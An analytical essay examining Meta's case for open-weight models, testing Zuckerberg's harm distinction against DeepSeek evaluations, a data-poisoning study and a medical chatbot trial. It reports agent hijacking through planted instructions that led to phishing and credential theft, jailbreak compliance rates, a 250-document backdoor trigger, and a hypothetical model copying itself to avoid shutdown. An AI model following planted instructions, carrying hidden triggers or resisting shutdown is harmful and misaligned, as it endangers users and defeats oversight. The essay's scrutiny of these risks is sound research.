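# Meta's distinction between unintentional and intentional harm in its safety case for open AI models

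## The safety argument in Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter

On 23 July 2024, Meta released a family of language models called Llama 3.1 and let the public download them. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why in a letter published the same day, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". In it, he divides the harm AI can do into unintentional and intentional harm. He argues that openly released models cause less unintentional harm, and that society can keep intentional harm in check. He says that open models will be safer than closed ones, which is a stronger claim than saying their benefits outweigh their risks.

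### Weights, fine-tuning and open-weight models

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In training, a program feeds the network text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later guesses. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company that trained it.

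After this stage, a model can continue a text, but it does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers and requests it should refuse. This is called fine-tuning, and anyone who has the weights can do it. A hospital can fine-tune a model on medical notes, and someone else can use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals.

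An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, and customers use the models over the internet. TIME explained when Llama 3.1 came out that this arrangement lets a company monitor how people use its models and bar bad actors. According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), making the weights public gives more people access to the model, lets them alter it more freely and run it on their own hardware, and leaves the developer unable to see how they use it or withdraw their access.

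Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, counts this as a real barrier to casual wrongdoers. Determined ones will have their own copy. The developer also cannot force users to install a corrected version.

The safeguards that keep a model from helping with harm include refusals trained into its weights, which fine-tuning can remove. They also include filters and monitoring, which are separate programs that someone running the model at home can leave out.

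### Llama 3.1 405B and its disputed name

The largest of the new models, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights. Meta's Llama Team (2024) reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that it was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, almost fifty times as many as the largest Llama 2 model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, it scored 87.3, against 89.1 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 89.9 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, it scored 51.1, against 53.6 for GPT-4o and 59.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So it was a little behind the best closed models of that summer, and the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional welcomed it as the first frontier model whose internals outside researchers could study in full.

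The model was easier to download than to run. At ordinary precision, it needs sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips across two machines. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) describes a compressed version that fits on a single server, but Meta acknowledges that the average developer would still find a model of this size challenging to use.

Meta calls Llama open source, but "open-weight" is the accurate term. By the usual definition, anyone may use open source software for any purpose. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires users to follow an acceptable use policy, and a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released must ask for separate permission, which Meta may refuse. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, argues in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that such terms discriminate against users and restrict fields of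 use, either of which disqualifies a licence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that Meta published the code for running Llama but not the code for training it. LWN's *Zuckerberg: Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) called the open source label "debatable at best", though it granted that Llama is more open than many alternatives.

The dispute over the name "open source" has some bearing on safety. Programmers find flaws in open source software by reading its source code, but nobody can read a model's 405 billion parameters that way. Outsiders can run the model, test it and probe its internals, which allows a good deal of scrutiny but is different from reading source code.

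Zuckerberg is frank about what Meta stands to gain. He writes that Apple's control of the iPhone has limited what Meta can build, and he does not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. Meta also does not make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away costs it little, and wide use of Llama would lead to improvements that Meta could use in its own products.

### The two definitions

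Zuckerberg calls harm unintentional when an AI system causes it although "those running" the system did not intend it, and intentional when a bad actor uses a model with the goal of causing it. As examples of unintentional harm, he says that present-day models may give bad health advice and that, in more futuristic scenarios, some people worry models may "unintentionally self-replicate or hyper-optimize goals" at humanity's expense. A model self-replicates when it copies its own weights to other computers and runs there. It hyper-optimises a goal when it pursues it so thoroughly that it ruins other things people care about.

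The distinction depends on what the people in charge of an AI system wanted, not on what the system was pursuing. Misaligned autonomous behaviour (action by an AI system towards ends that neither its developer nor its user wanted) therefore counts as unintentional harm, as does a mistake about a drug dose.

| Event | Did those running the system intend harm? | Was the system steering towards the result? | Category in the letter |
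|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose | No | No | Unintentional |
| A model copies itself to outside servers to avoid shutdown | No | Yes | Unintentional |
| A fraudster has a model write scam messages | Yes | Yes, on instruction | Intentional |

The letter's wording blurs whose intent is missing. Its definition refers to the intent of people, but its example applies the word "unintentionally" to the models. A model that pursued a goal to humanity's ruin would not be doing so by accident, in the way that it might get a dose wrong, so the harm would be unintentional only on the part of the humans.

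The distinction also depends on who runs the system. A company that keeps its weights private usually runs the model itself, but once the weights are public, whoever downloads them runs it. Whether a given harm from Llama is intentional therefore depends on what someone unknown to Meta meant to do.

The categories can also overlap. Suppose a thief hides instructions in a web page, and a company's AI assistant reads the page and hands over customer data. The company intended no harm, but the thief did, so both definitions apply. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of incident reports by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also divides harm into intentional and unintentional. It counts attacks on AI systems as intentional, so it would classify this case as intentional harm.

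Others who write about AI risk distinguish unintentional from intentional harm in much the same way as Zuckerberg. They differ over where to put loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct, limit or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it under malfunctions, separately from ordinary unreliability. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort the risks of open weights into misuse and accidents. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

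This partly supports Zuckerberg's argument, because if open and closed models carry the same risk of loss of control, that risk is no reason to prefer closed ones. However, Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, helped produce the framework. A lack of evidence is also weak support when people have had little chance to collect any. Tse and colleagues say they will add loss of control if the evidence changes.

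### The argument in eight steps

Zuckerberg writes in ordinary prose and does not number his steps. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. AI harm is unintentional when those running the system did not intend it, and intentional when a bad actor uses a model in order to cause it. This is a definition.
2. Bad health advice is unintentional harm, and so is the damage done by models that replicate themselves or hyper-optimise goals. This follows from the definition, provided nobody running the models wanted it.
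3. Unintentional harm covers the majority of people's concerns about AI, including most of the catastrophic scenarios. The definition puts those scenarios in the category. That they and the rest make up a majority is an empirical claim.
4. Open models cause less unintentional harm, because many outsiders can examine and correct them. This is the scrutiny argument, and it is empirical.
5. When judging misuse, one should start from whether a model enables more harm than a search engine already does. This is a rule about how to measure. The reason given for it, that models learn from information already on the internet, is empirical.
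6. Large institutions with more computing power can check individuals and small groups with less, as long as everyone has models of a similar generation. This is the balance-of-power argument, an empirical prediction.
7. Hostile states will obtain leading models whether or not companies close them, so closing them mainly hurts the United States and its allies. This too is an empirical prediction.
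8. Therefore open models will be safer than the alternatives.

The premises do not quite establish that open models are safer. The scrutiny argument gives open models an advantage on unintentional harm, while the steps about misuse show at most that intentional harm stays tolerable. Open models are safer overall only if that advantage outweighs whatever extra misuse open weights allow. Zuckerberg relies on the third premise here, but that premise is about the number of concerns rather than their severity, and one catastrophe could outweigh many smaller concerns.

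Six episodes test these steps. Outsiders' examination of the open models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, bears on the scrutiny argument. A medical advice trial that included Llama 3 bears on the second and fourth premises because it covers Zuckerberg's own example of unintentional harm. A Meta model's break-in to another company's systems tests the second and third premises, which put an AI's own conduct in the same category as a bad answer. Scam advertising on Meta's platforms tests the balance-of-power argument, and Chinese military research built on Llama tests the seventh premise, on hostile states. Meta's decisions on its later Muse models show how far the company acted on the conclusion. By July 2025, Zuckerberg was already urging care over what to release, as reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025).

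### Unintentional harm and the scrutiny argument

The letter opens by recalling that large technology companies once each built their own closed version of the operating system Unix, and few people imagined that any other approach could produce such advanced software. Then Linux, an open source system, caught on because it was cheaper and developers could change its code. Over time it also became more advanced and more secure, and it now runs most cloud computing. Zuckerberg expects AI to develop the same way. In the passage on safety, he claims that open source software has historically been more secure because many people could scrutinise it, and that open AI systems should be "significantly safer" for the same reason.

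For this to work with AI, outsiders must examine the model and find the flaw, and then a correction must reach the copies in use. Open weights clearly help outsiders examine the model. Tse and colleagues note that outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour and attack the model with the same tools an adversary would use. Some research on a model's inner workings is impossible without the weights.

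It is less certain that flaws will be found. Kapoor and colleagues caution that public weights make some kinds of scrutiny possible but don't guarantee that anyone will carry it out. They add that tracing how a bias arose requires the training data, which developers of open models commonly withhold. The comparison with Linux is weakest on correcting flaws, at least when open models are compared with closed ones. A company that runs its own model can correct it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version, which users may not adopt.

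Zuckerberg's other reason for confidence is Llama Guard, and he expects Llama together with such tools to be safer and more secure than closed models. Llama Guard 3, released along with Llama 3.1, is a small language model that Meta fine-tuned to read users' requests and the main model's answers and flag text that breaks safety rules. Developers set it up themselves and choose which categories of harm it should catch. In the Llama Team's tests, it cut rule-breaking answers by 65 percent on average but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. When it filtered both questions and answers in English, violations fell by 86 percent while wrongful refusals roughly doubled. The test sets were internal to Meta, so outsiders cannot reproduce the figures.

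Llama Guard 3 is quite well suited to preventing unintentional harm. It could catch some bad health advice, and a business that does not want its chatbot to give dangerous advice has every reason to install the filter and leave it on. But it was not built to detect a model acting for ends of its own, for example by copying itself to another server. It recognises fourteen categories of harm, including hate, defamation, specialised advice and the abuse of code-running tools, and none of them describes that kind of behaviour.

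Zuckerberg classifies catastrophe caused by an AI acting autonomously as unintentional harm, and the only safeguard he offers against it is transparency. He does not say what outsiders would look for in a model that might behave this way, or what anyone could do about the copies already downloaded if they found it. After one paragraph on unintentional harm, he says that most discussion of open-source safety is about intentional harm and turns to that. Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and Zvi Mowshowitz both object to this treatment.

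### The search-engine baseline

On misuse, Zuckerberg writes that Meta tests its models before release and that anyone else can test them too, since the weights are open. He argues that the starting point should be whether a model can do more harm than information people can quickly find on Google.

This is a version of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues had proposed a framework for measuring it five months earlier. Their framework is somewhat broader than Zuckerberg's because it compares open models with closed models as well as with older technology such as web search. They reviewed seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most past studies had not measured the added risk. Neither the people who warned of disaster nor those who dismissed the danger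 had shown whether open models added much to it.

Meta did run the comparison for Llama 3. In its cybersecurity study, 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half novices, first tried a hacking challenge using only the internet. They then tried a different challenge of similar difficulty using Llama 3.1 405B as well. The model made no significant difference to either group's performance. Everyone used the model second, so practice should, if anything, have improved their results with it, which makes the lack of a difference more convincing. But with only 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

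In a second study, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3, equipped with web search, hundreds of scientific papers and the ability to run code. Subject experts scored the plans on criteria such as accuracy and likelihood of success, and again found no significant gain from the model. The Llama Team concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger from biological or chemical weapons.

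These tests are sensible and support Zuckerberg's judgement of that model, but they provide little evidence about its successors. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* said on the day of release that the argument seemed sound while models could do little more than repeat their training data, but less certain for models that can reason and carry out plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that each release may add only a little risk, but many such releases can add up to a lot. If last year's open model becomes part of this year's baseline, a developer can meet the standard every time while the total risk keeps rising. Zuckerberg's wording avoids this problem by keeping a search engine as the baseline.

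### Small bad actors and hostile states

Zuckerberg does not expect the search-engine comparison to hold forever. He writes that individual bad actors may at some point use AI to devise entirely new harms from public information. His safety argument for that situation relies on the balance of power, and it differs for small actors and for states.

Zuckerberg argues that the greater computing power of large actors can protect against individuals and small groups who misuse open models. Open release gives everyone models of a similar generation, but governments and large companies have more chips than a criminal does. They can therefore run the same model on a far greater scale and use it to find and stop what the criminal attempts. As evidence, he says that Meta's stronger AI systems identify and stop threats on its social networks from less sophisticated actors who often use smaller systems.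 The argument holds only if large actors use their advantage against smaller ones and extra computing power decides the outcome. In TIME's report on the letter, critics doubted that defence could keep up with attack and that all large actors are benevolent. Zuckerberg returned to the idea in an August 2026 letter, in which PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power".

The computing argument is of little use against a state such as China, which has vast resources of its own. For such states, Zuckerberg argues that closed models would be stolen, because America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model's weights fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are nowhere near secure enough to protect them. He concludes that closing the models would leave them in the hands of a few large companies and the states the policy was meant to exclude, while universities,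 startups and small businesses went without. He would rather have American companies stay ahead by innovating openly and working closely with their government and its allies.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports Zuckerberg's premise that hostile states would get the leading models anyway. It cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. It also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. A successful theft might stay secret, but the public record up to that date shows only that hostile states might get the models.

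## Outside testing of DeepSeek's open models

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. By the end of that year, a US government agency and a security company had both run the weights on their own machines, without needing DeepSeek's help or permission, and reported serious faults. No other case supports the scrutiny argument as well. But the argument also depends on the faults being fixed once found, and the evidence for that is weaker.

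### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (a May 2025 revision of R1) and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 sets of test problems, some of them private. CAISI published the results on 30 September 2025 in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

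TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* noted that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights locally instead of using the company's online service. Testers with their own copy know exactly what they are measuring, whereas an online service can add filters and its operator can change the model between tests.

The security gaps were widest for agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as email. In agent hijacking, an attacker tries to divert the agent from the user's task by planting instructions in material it will read. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

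CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that it gets past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models. This result is less relevant to the scrutiny argument than the hijacking result, because the argument is about unintentional harm and someone who jailbreaks a model usually means harm, whereas a company running an agent doesn't want it hijacked.

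CAISI is not a neutral party. A White House plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its announcement quoted the Secretary of Commerce calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Its figures may still be right, and a sceptic with enough hardware can download the models and try similar attacks. CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, including the open-weight gpt-oss, so its results do not show that open models in general are easy to hijack.

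### CAISI's evaluations in 2026

A later model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did much better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026). It was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, picked the most effective one for each situation, and never succeeded in hijacking the model. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. This shows that a developer can release an open-weight model without DeepSeek's weakness, though it doesn't show that outside criticism of DeepSeek led Z.ai to do better.

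GLM-5.2's other safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI set that involved building exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) without a stated malicious purpose.

Outside testing also helps check what developers claim. DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro, its 2026 model, put it roughly level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74 percent against 81 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, it scored 44 percent against 78. CAISI chose its tests beforehand, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. The evaluation covered only capability and cost, so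 it does not show whether DeepSeek has done anything about hijacking.

Lack of access to the weights limited the testing of Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, came out on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The two agencies ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. They still found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits.

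### Insecure code and politically sensitive prompts

The security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party is likely to consider sensitive. These mentions were unrelated to the programming task.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added phrases describing the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan". They combined the phrases in 121 ways and sent each version of each task five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the code for security. A human analyst graded 85 of the answers as a check, and the grading model identified vulnerable code correctly 91 percent of the time.

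Without such phrases, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike describes this 43 percent increase as almost 50 percent. In one follow-up, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community with sign-up forms and an admin panel, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club produced much milder flaws.

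R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. It often wrote out a full plan for the task in its reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no external filter, so it could conclude that the refusals came from the model itself.

Of the 250 answers behind the Tibet figure, 68 were insecure, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the normal rate. With 121 combinations, a few would stand out by chance, and CrowdStrike reports no correction for this. But the subjects for which the company found significantly worse code were Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and chance would be no more likely to affect these than any others.

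CrowdStrike also sells security products and benefits from alarming findings, and independent evidence only partly supports this one. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, repeated CrowdStrike's explanation without testing anything. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports new tests with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States. R1's answers differed markedly from those of other models on the Chinese subjects and hardly at all on the American ones. The comparison models were mostly Western, which could exaggerate the difference. The results give good reason to think R1 treats the Chinese subjects unusually, but the claim about code still depends on CrowdStrike's experiment.

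If CrowdStrike is right, this is a very clear example of unintentional harm. A programmer in Tibet asks for payment software and gets software that leaks data, which neither the programmer nor anyone else running the model wanted. DeepSeek probably didn't want it either. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the company trained R1 to write bad code, and suggests that training it to follow the Party's views taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which made its work on unrelated tasks worse.

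### From finding a fault to fixing every copy

This kind of discovery can make people safer only if someone looks for faults, what they examine lets them see the fault, a fix exists, and the fix reaches every copy in use. Zuckerberg's confidence comes from open source software, where all of this often happens. Programmers describe it with the saying "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," which the writer Eric Raymond named after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux.

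An emergency in October 2026 shows how well the saying holds for ordinary software. PHP is an open source programming language that a large share of the world's websites use. On 21 October, its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in.

Anyone can read PHP's source code, and researchers and attackers have good reason to because so many websites depend on it. DeepSeek's models also attracted attention, but for reasons that won't apply to every model. R1 was famous, it came from a rival country, CAISI had instructions to test Chinese models, and CrowdStrike had a business interest in coding tools. An obscure fine-tuned version of R1 doesn't attract that attention. Kapoor and colleagues had this situation in mind when they cautioned that public weights don't guarantee scrutiny.

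A PHP auditor can point to the lines that cause a problem, while someone examining a model mostly has to try inputs and observe the outputs. These tests can entirely miss harms that appear only when ordinary people use the model.

The weights allow researchers to go further than this, and safety researchers have used Llama's in the same way. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal workings of different models. It identifies a pattern of activity in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Alibaba's Qwen3 that correspond to agreement with the Chinese government, and uses 30 questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square to measure how much these patterns affect the answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses the censorship in Chinese models to test ways of getting a model to reveal information it has learned but conceals.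 This is real scrutiny, but it is still much less direct than finding a bug by reading source code.

PHP's maintainers could change the faulty code and let others check the change. But *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November they patched seven more critical flaws, one of which was an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell.

A model has no faulty line of code to correct, so its developer, or anyone else with the weights, has to fine-tune it and then test whether the fix worked and whether it made something else worse. DeepSeek's releases show how unreliable this is. R1-0528 resisted attacks better than the original R1, but V3.1, which DeepSeek released about three months later, was less secure than R1-0528.

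Developers can also look for faults before they publish a model. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This seems wise, because a developer can still correct the model for everyone before publishing it. But the precaution is borrowed from closed development, since outsiders without access learn nothing during those two weeks.

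Getting a fix to every copy was hard even for PHP. A working exploit was circulating before the patches came out, and Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before them. Kelly (2026), in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, reported that security agencies were telling organisations to patch at once or take their systems offline. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP and how to confirm that the update had been installed. The new releases covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, and sites on 8.1 or older were the hardest to deal with, according to Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026).

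Still, a website owner who sees PHP version 8.4.27 knows that the October patch is in place. Models have no equally dependable label, because people alter them, rename them and build them into other products. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigated American companies' use of Chinese models and concluded that models derived from them are far harder to trace than equipment and can take months to replace. The committee wants American companies to use fewer Chinese models, so it has reason to stress the difficulty, but models descended from Llama would pose the same problem.

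CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had built by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Its code showed the same bias as R1's, often in a more extreme form. If DeepSeek fixed R1, the smaller model would still have the bias until someone fixed it too, and DeepSeek could not recall either model.

The audit of R1's political answers found a difference in the other direction. The copy of R1 that Amazon hosts for its customers did not give the unusual answers on Chinese subjects. Whatever the reason, this does not help people who run R1 themselves, and it means that finding no problem in one copy does not show that the others are free of it. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent between January 2025 and CAISI's report, so many people may already have had a copy when the agency published its warnings.

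### Faults that begin in pre-training

Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, an AI safety researcher and strong supporter of free software, criticised Zuckerberg's Linux comparison within days of the letter. He grants that open weights allow more people to test a model, use fine-tuning to fix some shallow problems and share the fixes. But he argues that the deeper problems come from pre-training, the stage before fine-tuning, and Meta did not release the text it used for that stage. If a model behaves badly, the cause could be Meta's original data, later fine-tuning by someone else or the instructions in a particular app, and outsiders can't trace the cause because they can't see most of these.

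They could not redo the pre-training either. Farrugia-Roberts notes that the Llama 3.1 models took 39.3 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. Unlike Linux users, who could rebuild their system from its source, Llama users have to wait for Meta to make a better model.

DeepSeek is in a similar position. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that the base model behind V3 was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This disclosure is helpful, but a general description doesn't let anyone search the documents for the source of a fault.

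The objection became more pressing in October 2025, when Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model. They found that a model with 13 billion parameters needed no more of them than one with 600 million. The behaviour was harmless (the model produced gibberish when the prompt contained a certain phrase), and R1 is some fifty times larger than the biggest model in the study. But a few hundred documents are a tiny fraction of any large model's training data, and only whoever planted them would know which phrase to look for.

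CrowdStrike, by contrast, did not need to see any of DeepSeek's data to find a behaviour that depended on certain words. As the company acknowledges, political subjects were an obvious place to look in a Chinese model. Nobody would think to test an arbitrary phrase a saboteur had chosen. So Farrugia-Roberts is too pessimistic if he means that outsiders will miss whatever comes from training, but he is right about faults that nobody has a reason to suspect. Publishing the data would help with these, though perhaps less than one might hope, since someone would still have to spot 250 bad documents among billions.

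### What outsiders can learn about closed models

A fairly strong reply on Zuckerberg's behalf is that closed models do worse on nearly all of this. Their training data is at least as secret, they are just as vulnerable to poisoning, and outsiders cannot examine their weights. If R1 had been closed, CrowdStrike could still have seen it refuse to help Falun Gong, but could not have told whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter DeepSeek had put in front of it.

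Government testers, however, now get more access to closed models than the public does. For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI measured the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards (the filters around the models) switched off. Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general release, so officials could examine it before most customers could use it. CAISI used the models through cloud services instead of holding the weights, and the refusals trained into the models stayed in place.

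This arrangement depends on the companies' consent. CAISI needed no consent to download GLM-5.2, and it could also have removed the model's trained refusals but chose not to. It therefore describes its misuse figures as a lower bound.

This kind of access narrows open models' advantage in finding faults, but closed developers keep their advantage in fixing them. Zuckerberg's claim that open models should be "significantly safer" holds only if finding the extra faults matters more than having copies that never get repaired. The DeepSeek case provides plenty of evidence that outsiders find faults, but very little that their findings led to repairs.

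Special access can't replace the ability of unconnected people to check one another's work. The British institute UK AISI ran its own tests of GLM-5.2 and found that the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. This agrees with CAISI's estimate. A university with enough servers could download GLM-5.2 and see whether both agencies were right, but it would need Anthropic's agreement to test Mythos Preview with its filters off.

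## A medical advice trial that included Llama 3

CAISI and CrowdStrike found DeepSeek's faults without involving ordinary users. Zuckerberg's letter gives bad health advice as its everyday example of unintentional harm. Testing without users is less suited to that harm, because the outcome also depends on what patients tell the model and how they act on its answer.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomised trial of three models, including Llama 3, with 1,298 adults in the UK. Given a full description of a case, the models nearly always named a relevant illness. But people who consulted them were no better at choosing what to do than people who used their usual sources, and were worse at naming the illness.

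### The design

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

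Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searched the internet before answering) or a control group. Participants in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

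Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the team collected 600 answers per group. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they considered. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. The team had published its plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards. It later added the tests of the models on their own to help explain the results.

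### How people did with and without a chatbot

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model alone: chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

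In all three chatbot groups, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in choosing the correct course of action. Overall, participants chose correctly 43 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

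For a sick person, choosing the right place to seek care probably matters more than knowing the name of the illness, and the chatbots made no measurable difference to that choice. The trial is therefore better evidence that they failed to help than that they did harm. Its control group resembles the search-engine baseline that Zuckerberg proposes for misuse. Compared with that group, people using Llama 3 were no worse at choosing where to seek care but clearly worse at identifying the illness.

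### Llama 3 compared with GPT-4o

Bean and colleagues included Llama 3 because its weights are public, which makes it a likely base for specialised medical models. Cohere had also published the weights of Command R+, so GPT-4o was the only closed model in the trial.

When the models were tested on their own, GPT-4o chose the right course of action much more often than Llama 3, while Llama 3 was slightly better at naming conditions. When people used the models, the two groups' results were close. These results don't suggest that people are either safer or less safe with an open-weight model.

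The design could not have shown much about openness anyway. The models differed in size, training and much else, and GPT-4o was the only closed one, so the effect of closed weights can't be separated from its other differences. Participants used the same chat window for every model and didn't know which one they had. This made the comparison fair, but it left out the outside testing and correction over time that openness is supposed to contribute. Llama 3 had been public for only about four months when the trial began.

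### What went wrong in the conversations

In one scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache. The case is based on a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain and needs emergency treatment. The doctors' list also included meningitis, so someone who answered "urgent primary care, because it could be meningitis" would get the condition right but the course of action wrong.

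In Bean and colleagues' transcripts, two participants described this case to GPT-4o in similar terms. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. A doctor would have asked both how quickly the pain started. Lying down in a dark room is ordinary advice for a migraine, so a filter such as Llama Guard would probably not have flagged it.

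Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99.2 percent of the time when given the full scenario, but only 67 percent of the time when a participant described the case to it. Participants then left many of those correct suggestions out of their final answers.

Part of the trouble was that people left out details the models needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message was incomplete in 16 of them. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. People also struggled to judge the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly more than among the models' suggestions. Some participants did correct a model. When Llama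 3 misread the symptoms of renal colic (pain usually caused by a kidney stone), the participant steered it back to the right conclusion.

Medical training may help with both problems. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5 percent of cases, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. The cases were different, though, and Bean and colleagues cite another study in which a model helped doctors only marginally.

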